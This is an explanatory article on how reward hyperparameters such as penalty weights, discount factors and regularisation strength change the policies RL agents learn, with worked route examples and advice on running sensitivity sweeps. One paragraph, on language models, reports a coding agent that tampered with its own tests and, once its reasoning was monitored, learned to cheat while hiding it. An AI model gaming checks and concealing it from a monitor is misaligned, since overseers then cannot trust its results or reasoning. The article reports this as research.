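# Reward hyperparameter sensitivity in reinforcement learning: testing it, and designing rewards that need less tuning

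## Reward hyperparameters and what it means to be insensitive to them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, called the reward function. It usually contains constants whose values the task does not determine, such as the penalty for a collision or the value of a saved minute relative to a litre of fuel. These constants are reward hyperparameters. Some reward functions produce much the same behaviour whether a constant is 1 or 100, while with others a modest change turns a careful agent into a reckless one, or into one that does nothing.

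### States, rewards and policies

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, perhaps its own position and that of the people nearby) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to the step. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

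Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards often count for less:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze where the only reward is a 1 at the exit and γ is 0.99. An agent that gets out in 16 steps has a return of about 0.85, and one that takes 200 steps has a return of about 0.13. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under a given reward function. We use the expected return because chance may affect both the environment and the choice of action.

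Work on reward design often uses two training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it did than the average at that point, and makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction per update, such as 20 per cent, because unrestrained updates often ruin the policy. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), keeps this restraint but drops PPO's critic, a second network that estimates the average. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the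 same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### A reward and the numbers in it

Many rewards that deal with safety have this form:

reward = task reward − λ × cost

The cost measures something unwanted, and λ is the penalty weight. For example, a warehouse robot might earn 10 for delivering a parcel. The short route runs down an aisle where people walk, and using it incurs one unit of cost. A detour avoids the aisle, but the task reward is 2 lower because of the extra time. Without discounting, the return is 10 − λ for the aisle, 8 for the detour, and 0 for staying parked.

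The penalty weight is the obvious hyperparameter, but the designer also chooses the 10, the 2 and any threshold inside the cost, such as the distance at which a passing robot counts as too close. Real reward functions have more hyperparameters. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained more than 500 policies, most of them for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Its reward combines three terms: the fingertip's distance from its target, muscular effort and a bonus for completing the task. Each term has a weight, and the effort term has further coefficients.

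Learning hyperparameters belong to the training algorithm. Unlike reward hyperparameters, they change how the agent learns without changing what the designer has asked it to do. One example is PPO's clipping range, the fraction that limits each update. Schulman and colleagues tried ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on seven simulated robot tasks and got average scores of 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Changing the clipping range did not change which policies were optimal for those tasks, whereas moving λ from 1 to 3 changes the warehouse robot's optimal route.

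The literature does not always distinguish reward hyperparameters from algorithm hyperparameters. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) groups learning rates, discount factors and the parameters of reward shaping (extra reward meant to guide learning) as hyperparameters that experts fix before training. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) formally separate reward weights and an overall reward scale from the algorithm's settings. Google DeepMind (2020) similarly distinguishes algorithm design, which aims at agents that achieve high reward, from reward design, which aims at reward functions that capture the intended outcome. The distinction matters when reading claims of robustness. For example, *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity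 in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how an algorithm's performance depends on its own settings, so a good result there does not show how sensitive performance is to the penalty weight.

The discount factor, γ, can be classed as either a reward hyperparameter or an algorithm hyperparameter. Dierkes and colleagues tune it alongside the learning rate. Patterson and colleagues say that a discount added to an undiscounted task to help learning belongs to the algorithm, and that performance should then be measured by the undiscounted return. But γ is also part of the objective the agent maximises, so it can change the optimal policy, just as a reward weight can. A penalty of 100 that falls fifty steps after the action that caused it counts for about 61 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.5 at γ = 0.9. Someone who lowers γ to speed up training may therefore remove nearly all the effect of a safety penalty.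 Under either classification, anyone testing a penalty weight needs to hold γ fixed and state its value.

### Two kinds of insensitivity

A reward can be insensitive to a hyperparameter in two senses, one concerning the problem the designer poses and the other concerning the trained agent. The reward has policy insensitivity over a range of hyperparameter values if the same policy is optimal throughout that range. It has performance insensitivity if the trained agent's task metric, a fixed measure of what the designer wants, stays acceptable throughout the range. The hyperparameter's working range is the interval over which the metric stays acceptable.

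The warehouse robot shows that policy insensitivity can hold even when training is sensitive to λ. The detour is optimal for every λ above 2 (the switching value, where one optimal policy gives way to another), so it is optimal at both 3 and 300. But an untrained robot moves more or less at random and will stray into the aisle. At λ = 3, the reward from one delivery is larger than the penalty for a stray. When λ is 300, a single stray cancels out more than 37 deliveries by the detour, and the algorithm may learn to stay parked before it finds that route. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. With a heavy collision penalty, the algorithm can correctly conclude that its current policy is too dangerous to drive with, and training then gets stuck at not moving.

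Performance can also be insensitive to a reward hyperparameter even when the optimal policy is sensitive to it. Suppose the warehouse task requires only that parcels arrive within ten minutes and that the robot touches nobody, and that a slow robot can meet both requirements on either route. Moving λ from 1 to 3 then switches the optimal policy from the aisle to the detour, while the task metric stays at 100 per cent.

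Even when a reward function has the right optimal policy, the trained policy can fall far short of it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used a grid world in which the agent must drink at one corner before it can eat at another, and the task metric is the number of time steps it spends not hungry. One of the paper's reward functions has the right optimal policy, at least when food and water are in adjacent corners. With that reward function, the DDQN algorithm accumulated 232,055 such steps over 5,000 training episodes, while the A2C algorithm accumulated 107. This comparison varied the algorithm and kept the reward constants fixed, so it doesn't measure a working range for the constants.

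The simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a displayed colour. Every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave 100 per cent success, provided the reward had no effort term. Weights of 0 and 0.25 mostly left the finger hovering near the button without pressing it. Learning speed still varied within the working range. Training converged after 12 million steps at a weight of 8, 17 million at 50 and 24 million at 100. Each run had 35 million steps. With a budget of 15 million, the range would probably have looked much narrower, which is a reason to read any published range together with its training budget.

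The range of weights that works also depends on how often the agent can earn the reward. When the arm had to track a moving target and received the bonus at every time step on target, a weight of 8 made tracking worse, while weights between 0.125 and 1 worked well. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* suggests that the difference arises because the repeated bonuses add up over an episode. So a range found on one task may not carry over to another, even if the two formulas look alike.

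### Why the task metric must stand outside the reward

The return recorded during training is a poor measure for comparing settings because it depends on the hyperparameter being tested. A robot that drives down the aisle earns 9.5 at a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 but 9 at λ = 1, even though it drives exactly the same way. A worse problem is that the return can stay constant while the robot fails at its task. A robot that never leaves its bay earns 0 at every λ, so a plot of return against penalty weight is flat even though no parcel arrives.

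Dierkes and colleagues formally define two objectives. The agent trains on the inner objective, which is the return. The outer objective scores whole episodes by what the designer wants, and training never uses it. This score is the time taken to land for a simulated lunar lander, the distance covered for walking robots, and the amount of dirt wiped off a table for a robot arm. Changing a reward weight doesn't change how these scores are calculated, so scores from different weights are comparable. Because the outer objective doesn't have to guide learning, it can be much cruder than a reward, even just a single success or failure per episode.

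Published sensitivity tables do not always meet this standard. *Evidence-RL* (2026), on training models for visual reasoning, varies the weight of an evidence term from 0 to 0.20 and concludes that the default lies in a stable region. The supporting table gives the reward's standard deviation and the share of cases in which the reward is not constant, which is between 96 and 100 per cent. These are useful checks on training, because an algorithm such as GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, but they don't measure whether the answers are right. A weight of 0, which removes the evidence term, also scores 100 per cent, so the share of non-constant rewards does not distinguish a well-chosen weight from having no evidence term.

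Booth and colleagues point out that an external metric is itself hard to specify in many real tasks, and Knox and colleagues found no established method for deciding how well a measure of driving fits the interests of the people it affects. These problems are a reason to work on the metric before the reward weights, but they don't make the return a good substitute for the metric.

### Weights that are supposed to matter

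Some weights state how much of one good the designer will give up for another, as when a delivery firm weighs fuel against time. Changing such a weight should change behaviour, since otherwise the firm could not use it to express a preference. Knox and colleagues distinguish terms that measure outcomes people care about from shaping terms that only hint at how to achieve them. An agent that gives up some fuel economy to avoid collisions performs better overall if the weights are set correctly. Giving up safety to collect more of a shaping reward, such as one for staying in the centre of the lane, makes performance worse. The designer therefore wants behaviour to change little when a shaping weight changes. For a weight that trades off real goals, it is reasonable to ask that behaviour shift gradually and in the intended direction, without a sudden collapse.

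A claim that a reward is insensitive to a weight means little without a specific metric, because we may want the same weight to affect some metrics and not others. In the button-pressing task, a higher effort weight stopped the simulated arm from hitting a button with the back of its hand, which is the kind of change an effort term is meant to produce. But under three of the four effort models, weights above 10 also kept the arm from completing the task. The weight should affect the style of movement without affecting the success rate.

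### Why safety raises the stakes

Designers mostly find their constants by trying some, watching the agent and adjusting. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function that way. In a simulator, this takes computing time (12 to 72 hours per training run for the simulated arm). With a car on a public road or a robot among people, a bad trial may injure someone, and the designer has to choose the constants beforehand. Trial and error has also failed to catch bad constants. Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions for autonomous driving and found that seven give a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays safely parked.

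In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) describe penalty terms as a current practice for making an agent's decisions safe, and warn that designers can hardly foresee where along its path the agent will meet the action that matters. A deployed system also encounters conditions that the tuning never covered. When Booth and colleagues had 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design rewards for the food-and-water grid, 83 per cent produced one whose optimal policy was right with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent produced one that was also right with them in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty. This did no harm when the corners were adjacent, but when they were opposite, the optimal policy was to stay at the water and never eat.

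## How the best policy changes as a reward weight changes

For any one policy, a plot of expected return against a penalty weight is a straight line. The line starts at the policy's return without the penalty and slopes down in proportion to the average harm the policy causes. The optimal policy at a given weight is the one whose line is highest there. As the weight changes, the same policy stays optimal until another policy's line crosses above its line.

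### Three policies and a fall penalty

Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and pays 0.5 for each step. A safe route takes 10 steps, with a 1 per cent chance of falling on the last one. A risky route takes 4 steps, with a 10 per cent chance of falling on the last one. A fall forfeits the goal reward and costs a penalty P. The agent can also refuse to set out, which pays 0. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

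- safe route: 0.99 × 10 − 10 × 0.5 − 0.01P = 4.9 − 0.01P
- risky route: 0.90 × 10 − 4 × 0.5 − 0.1P = 7 − 0.1P
- refusal: 0

The two routes have equal returns when 0.09P = 2.1, which gives a switching value of P = 23.3. The safe route's return reaches zero at P = 490. So the risky route is optimal below 23.3, the safe route between 23.3 and 490, and refusal above 490. In general, the switching value between two policies is the difference between their returns at P = 0, divided by the difference between their chances of a fall.

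If the task metric is the share of trips on which the agent takes the safe route, and training finds the optimal policy, the working range is 23.3 to 490. Weights of 50 and 400 therefore produce the same agent, but raising the weight from 20 to 25 crosses the lower limit and changes the fall rate by a factor of ten.

The best achievable return has no matching jump. At P = 23.3 both routes return 4.67, so a plot of the best return against P only changes slope there, while the fall rate drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the upper surface of such lines as piecewise linear and convex, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value has this shape for any number of reward weights.

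Because of convexity, each line that takes over as P rises is flatter than the one before, so the optimal policy's fall rate never increases. If agents trained with a higher penalty fall more often, the cause is training or chance, not the reward function. Convexity also means that a policy that is optimal at two values of P is optimal at every value between them. This is not guaranteed for trained agents, because a heavy penalty can leave them standing still.

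A policy's return plots as a straight line when the hyperparameter multiplies a term of the reward. Return is a curve when plotted against the discount factor γ or a distance threshold, so a policy may be optimal at two values of γ but not between them. Changing γ also changes the penalties at which the best policy switches. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 shrinks the range of penalties for which the safe route is best from 23.3–490 to about 62–149, mainly because the longer route reaches the goal later, so the goal counts for less.

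### How the range shrinks as risks become more alike

Let q be the chance of a fall on the safe route, and keep the chance on the risky route at 10 per cent. The safe route is then optimal when P is between 3/(0.1 − q) − 10 and 5/q − 10. The 3 is the step cost that the risky route saves, and the 5 is the total reward from the safe route without a fall. Both formulas subtract 10 because an agent that falls already loses the goal reward.

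| Safe route's chance of a fall | Safe route is optimal from P = | to P = | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.3 | 490 | 21 |
| 2% | 27.5 | 240 | 8.7 |
| 4% | 40 | 115 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 50 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 6% | 65 | 73.3 | 1.1 |

At 6.25 per cent all three lines meet at P = 70 and the range disappears. The range also shrinks if the risky route becomes safer while the safe route stays at 1 per cent. It runs from 65 to 490 when the risky route's chance of a fall is 5 per cent, and disappears at 1.6 per cent. A twentyfold error in the penalty may therefore not matter in one building, while even a small error may matter in another where the detour is only slightly safer.

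If the safe route's chance of a fall is above 6.25 per cent, no value of P makes it optimal. Suppose the chance is 7 per cent. An agent that takes the risky route 70 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses also falls 7 per cent of the time, but it averages 4.9 before penalties, against the safe route's 4.3. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the general rule that when the objective is a positively weighted sum, the candidates for the optimum are the policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the achievable combinations. The safe route lies inside that boundary. The designer may still prefer it because it reaches the goal 93 per cent of the time and the mixture only 63 per cent, but tuning P cannot express that preference. Adding a penalty of 5 for refusing makes the safe route optimal for P between 90 and 133, but gives the designer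 another constant to choose.

The jumps are this large because the example offers only three policies. With fifty routes of graded risk, the agent could move through many of them in small steps as P rose. With a continuous choice, the jumps can disappear. Suppose a robot chooses its speed v, the loss from delay is c/v, and the expected loss from falls is r·v·P, where c and r are constants. The best speed is √(c/(rP)), so quadrupling P halves the speed.

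### The discontinuity theorem

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a general account of such jumps. It studies when a small enough change in a reward function guarantees a small change in the optimal policy, and it splits the map from reward function to optimal policy into two steps.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Action values change continuously with the rewards, because if no single reward changes by more than ε, no action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99.

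The second step picks the action with the highest value, so the policy can change abruptly here. If the best action's value exceeds the next best's by a gap g, it remains best as long as 2ε/(1 − γ) is less than g. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the best action's value falls and the other's rises. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also proves that small changes can alter the optimal action only in states with a small gap. When two actions tie, the gap is zero, so even a tiny change may make one better than the other.

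Xu proves the discontinuity by working backwards from the action values:

1. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie in some state, and the policy takes a₁.
2. Raise the value of a₂ in that state by ε, and leave the other tied actions as they were.
3. Find the reward function that produces these new values. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[max Q(s′, a′)], where E is the average over possible next states s′.
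4. The first term on the right has moved by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so the reward has moved by at most (1 + γ)ε.

However small ε is, a₂ is now the only optimal action, so the optimal policy has to switch to it. Randomising among tied actions doesn't prevent an abrupt change. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over m tied actions, (m − 1)/m of that probability moves onto a₂, which is half for two actions and nine-tenths for ten.

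An arbitrarily small reward change can change the best policy only when policies tie exactly; in a near-tie, the change must be large enough to close the gap. At P = 25 the safe route leads by 0.15, and P must fall by 1.7 before the risky route overtakes it. The proof also uses the most damaging direction of change, whereas adjusting a penalty changes the reward along only one fixed direction. For example, two routes that are equally long and equally safe tie at every value of P, so adjusting P never makes one better than the other.

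A jump does not always do harm, since both policies have the same return at the weight where the best policy switches. It matters when the policies differ in something the reward leaves out or weights wrongly. Designers can also make use of ties by adding a term that breaks them. Xu discusses a reward for language models, from Aggarwal and Welleck, that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token (a word or part of one) by which the reasoning misses a requested length. Among correct answers that would otherwise tie, the one closest to that length scores best. But this weight also has a value at which the best answer switches. At 0.0003, a correct answer that misses the length by more than 3,333 tokens scores below zero, and so below a wrong answer of the right length.

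### What the theorem covers in language models

Developers often train one language model with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for mathematics. Xu models this as a single effective reward, the weighted sum

R_eff(s, a) = w₁(s)·R₁(s, a) + … + w_N(s)·R_N(s, a)

where the weights may depend on the text so far and always add up to 1. The discontinuity carries over: if two actions tie under the effective reward, arbitrarily small changes to the component rewards can switch the policy. The proof makes the same small change to every component.

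The result depends on the weights staying fixed while the rewards change. Xu suggests that this could describe a system with a separate, frozen module that decides which reward is relevant. Ordinary training has no such module, and whatever trade-off the model learns may shift when a reward changes. Xu acknowledges that the stability results would then no longer apply as stated. The effective reward also differs somewhat from what developers maximise, which is the average reward over a mixture of prompts. Xu shows that the two objectives coincide if every task draws on the same prompts and the weights are constant, but mathematics and safety tasks hardly meet these conditions.

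The assumption of exact ties is more realistic. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise gives the same score to every line of reasoning that ends correctly, so training language models with this reward produces a huge number of ties. A learned reward model that outputs a decimal number will rarely produce an exact tie, though near-ties may be common. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) expect that in reinforcement learning generally, optimal policies vary continuously with the reward except at sparse breaks. They present this as an observation from practice and do not measure how sparse the breaks are.

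Xu trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 72-billion-parameter model, on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each type. Slightly modifying the safety reward model shifted scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. This is weak evidence for a cliff. Xu does not give the size of the modification and reports only one trained model per condition, so the shifts could reflect ordinary variation between runs, which the paper describes as common. Xu also acknowledges in the appendix that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation.

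Xu also reviews a case from Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a coding agent that had learned to tamper with the tests of its own code. They added a penalty whenever a monitor detected signs of cheating in the agent's written reasoning. The agent passed more tests honestly, but it also learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. This result is easier to explain with the straight lines than with the theorem. A penalty for detected cheating lowers the return of open cheating but does not change the return of undetected cheating. If undetected cheating earns more than honest work, no penalty weight makes honesty optimal.

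### What training does near a switching value

The theorem describes optimal policies, which training algorithms only approach. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO training when an imperfect checker passes or fails each answer. Let J be the chance that the checker passes a correct answer minus the chance that it passes a wrong one. J is the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers, so the optimal policy switches between them at J = 0. In their model, GRPO drives the share of wrong answers towards 0 when J is positive and towards 1 when it is negative, provided the model starts with some answers of each kind. They also added artificial errors to the checker while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

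When J is above zero, it affects only the speed of learning. In the model, if additional false passes halve J, GRPO eventually needs about twice as many updates to reach the same low share of wrong answers. When the gap is small, a training run of fixed length may therefore stop before the better policy becomes dominant, and a sharp switch between policies can look like a gradual slope on a measured sensitivity curve.

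GRPO also handles ties differently from both rules in Xu's proof, which are to follow a fixed preference among equally good answers or to spread probability evenly across them. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the good answer that was most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to a feedback loop in which each outcome's update is multiplied by its current probability, so a small early lead grows even when all outcomes earn the same reward. Two runs with identical reward constants but different starting points can therefore settle on different behaviour, and an experimenter could mistake the difference for an effect of the constants.

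### Smoothing the jump

Regularisation replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a graded one. One common form adds β times the policy's entropy to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β). With two actions, the better one has probability

1 / (1 + exp(−gap/β))

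When the values of two actions differ by 0.1, a softmax policy with temperature β picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and over 99.9 per cent of the time at β = 0.01. If the two actions are tied, it picks each half the time, and a tiny change in the reward changes those probabilities only slightly.

Xu proves that, in general, if no reward changes by more than ε, the action probabilities in any state shift by at most ε/(2β(1 − γ)). The policy therefore no longer jumps for any positive β, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 it is 500ε, so it doesn't rule out a complete change of policy when rewards change by 0.002.

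A smoothed policy sometimes takes the worse action by design. Xu warns that a language model may then give flawed answers whose value is close to that of the best answer. In the route example, smoothing also narrows the working range if the agent makes a single choice among the three options, with probabilities proportional to exp(return/β), and the designer requires the safe route at least 95 per cent of the time.

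| β | Penalties that meet the requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 (no regularisation) | 23.3 to 490 |
| 0.1 | 26.6 to 461 |
| 1 | 59 to 196 |
| 2 | none (the best P gives about 86%) |

At β = 1 and P = 50, the agent takes the risky route 8 per cent of the time, and its overall fall rate is 1.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The policy no longer switches suddenly at P = 23.3, but the designer has to set the penalty well above that value to bring the fall rate close to 1 per cent.

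Developers of language models usually regularise towards a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that, for a single choice, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(Q/β). Actions with equal Q keep the ratio they had in the reference model, and an action with higher Q has to overcome any lower reference probability. If its Q is higher by 0.1 but the reference model chooses it only 1 per cent of the time, its probability is 2.7 per cent at β = 0.1 and 99.6 per cent at β = 0.01. A β that seems mild may therefore cancel most of the reward's effect on a safe response that the reference model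 seldom gives.

The same derivation shows that every action the reference model might take keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be negligible, so the paper's conclusion that the policy cannot collapse onto a few answers is too strong for practical purposes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, found that when regularisation is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy itself tends to be concentrated. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that when β is small enough, any advantage in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the original model. Xu's perturbation experiment used a KL weight of 0.001. If we treat a whole answer as one action, the same kind of bound allows the policy to change completely when the reward changes by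 0.002, so the regularisation was too weak to guarantee stability.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the policy concentrates far more gradually if developers reverse the usual direction and measure it from the reference to the new policy. For this reversed form, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best strategy gets at least 1 − δ of the probability once gap/β reaches (1 − ν)/δ, where ν is the strategy's share in the reference model. If two strategies start at half each, the better one reaches a 99 per cent share when gap/β is about 50, compared with 4.6 for the usual form.

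### Reward scale becomes a hyperparameter

Without regularisation, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With regularisation, the policy depends on Q/β, so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, and the agent favours the better action more strongly. For example, if two actions' Q-values differ by 0.1 and β = 0.1, the multiplication widens the gap to 1 and raises the better action's probability from 73 per cent to over 99.9 per cent.

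*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus. The original version left β at 1 and adjusted the reward scale instead. In training on a simulated four-legged robot, small rewards produced a nearly uniform policy that failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, the policy improved quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic, explored too little and settled on poor behaviour. The best scale varied between environments and, according to the paper, was the only hyperparameter that needed tuning.

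In a later version, the designer sets a target entropy, and the algorithm adjusts β during training to keep the policy's entropy near that target (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The target is still a hyperparameter, but it does not depend on the units of the reward. If all rewards grow tenfold, β can also grow tenfold, leaving the policy unchanged.

If β is fixed, rescaling the rewards can undo the effect of a well-chosen penalty. At P = 100 and β = 0.1, the agent in the route example takes the safe route almost every time. If an engineer divides all rewards by 100 so that none exceeds 1 in size, the safe route is still optimal, but the agent takes it only 46 per cent of the time, refuses 31 per cent of the time and takes the risky route 23 per cent of the time. Its fall rate nearly triples, to 2.8 per cent. Anyone who publishes a working range for a penalty therefore needs to state β and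 the scale of the rewards, including any rescaling inside the algorithm.

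## How to run a sensitivity sweep

In the route example, we could calculate the working range of the fall penalty because we knew each route's length and risk. For most real tasks, the designer has to measure the range by training agents at a series of values and scoring each agent on the task metric. This is called a sweep, and plotting the scores against the hyperparameter's values gives a sensitivity curve. The route example is still useful for checking how a sweep works, because we know the working range is 23.3 to 490.

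### Fix the metrics before training

The designer first chooses a task metric and a separate safety metric, and decides what level of each is acceptable. Suppose the route agent must reach the goal on at least 85 per cent of trips and fall on at most 2 per cent. The task metric is acceptable at every penalty up to 490, including 0, because the risky route reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time. The fall rate is acceptable at every penalty above 23.3, with no upper limit, because an agent that never sets out never falls. The working range is therefore 23.3 to 490, and a designer who measured only falls would miss its upper limit.

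Like the task metric, the safety metric should be measured separately from the reward, for example as a count of falls or collisions. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports constraint violations separately from reward. At fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2, its agent had high violation costs and a low combined score for reward and cost, so those weights were too small by both measures.

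Patterson and colleagues also recommend training every agent for the same number of time steps, not the same number of episodes. Otherwise, if a heavy penalty makes an agent stand still until each episode times out, it gets far more experience than an agent that finishes quickly. The time limit on an episode should be the same throughout the sweep and fairly long. When Patterson and colleagues cut off episodes of a standard hill-climbing task at 200 steps instead of 10,000, the algorithm they tested looked better and more consistent, because the short limit hid the worst episodes.

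### Choose a wide range and space it by ratio

The range should be wide enough for the agent to fail at both ends. If the lowest penalty tested gives a safe agent, the sweep hasn't reached the lower end of the working range. For some hyperparameters, a sweep may reach only one end. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) varied the penalty factor of USL, a safe-learning method. When the factor was too small, the cost sometimes failed to settle, but all sufficiently large values gave almost identical learning curves. In such a case, the designer should report the largest value tested and say that no upper limit appeared.

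When the right scale is unknown, each value should be a fixed multiple of the one before. Even steps of 100 from 0 to 1,000 would put four penalties inside the route example's working range, but would narrow the lower end only to between 0 and 100. Powers of 10 would put only one value, 100, inside the range. Powers of 2, which Patterson and colleagues describe as a common choice for learning rates, would put 32, 64, 128 and 256 inside it, while 16 and 512 would fail.

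The sweep can then be refined near the two ends of the working range. Testing powers of 2 shows only that this range spans a factor of between 8 and 32. Testing one more value between the working and failing values at each end, at about 22.6 and 362, narrows the factor to between 11 and 23. The true factor is 21. It also helps to test a value of 0 as a control, since a ratio scale doesn't include it. If the agent does just as well without the term, a flat curve only shows that the term has no effect.

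### Decide what happens to the learning hyperparameters

The designer can keep the learning hyperparameters fixed throughout the sweep or retune them at every penalty value. A sweep with fixed settings takes less compute and shows the effect of changing only the penalty. Retuning shows how well each penalty can work, since settings that suit one reward may not suit another. The designer should report which method they used, because the two can give different working ranges.

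Keeping the other settings fixed across the sweep usually favours the default penalty, because the designer tuned them for it. Patterson and colleagues warn about this problem in ablations, which remove one component of an agent to see what it contributes. If the designer retunes the settings for each penalty instead, every penalty should get the same tuning budget, and the final scores should come from seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) that weren't used in tuning.

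Fresh seeds matter because the highest of several noisy averages is usually an overestimate. Patterson and colleagues ran 1,000 tuning experiments with the DQN algorithm, and about 96 per cent overstated the average performance of the best configuration. The same bias arises when choosing a penalty. If five penalties are equally good, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each penalty gets three seeds, the apparent winner's score will be about 3.4 points too high on average.

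### Run enough seeds

Runs with identical settings can produce different agents, and the number of runs needed depends on how large this variation is compared with the difference that matters. A common rule of thumb is

runs per value ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between seeds ÷ difference)²

This gives about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, gives similar figures. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. The standard deviation has to be measured across separate training runs, not across checkpoints of one run or across test questions.

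Some training set-ups vary much less between seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained two methods on the same three seeds and found gains of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation between seeds was about half a point, so three seeds were enough to make the gain convincing. Using the same seeds for every hyperparameter value also helps, because the designer can compare runs that share a starting point.

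In other cases a single seed is misleading. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant on competition mathematics. In the main experiment, the variant raised single-attempt accuracy from 7.6 to 8.6 per cent, but at the two other seeds it scored slightly lower than GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the variant beat GRPO at all three seeds. *QLPO* (2026) tests a method for shortening answers. The method changed accuracy by less than the variation between seeds, but it made answers from a 7-billion-parameter model 27 per cent shorter. A designer may therefore need more seeds for one metric than for another.

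To find a working range, the designer only needs to tell whether each value is acceptable, not rank every pair of neighbouring values. A few seeds may be enough for a penalty that performs far above the required level, so it makes sense to do most of the runs near the ends of the range.

Detecting rare failures takes more runs than estimating average performance. On one of Patterson and colleagues' test tasks, about 5 per cent of DQN runs did very badly, so ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including none of these failures. If one training run in twenty produces an unsafe agent, the designer needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. They also advise against discarding runs that diverge, since a failed run is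 part of the result.

### Draw the curve and read it

The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that the step from 16 to 32 is as wide as the step from 256 to 512. The task metric and the safety metric should each have a curve, with its acceptable level marked.

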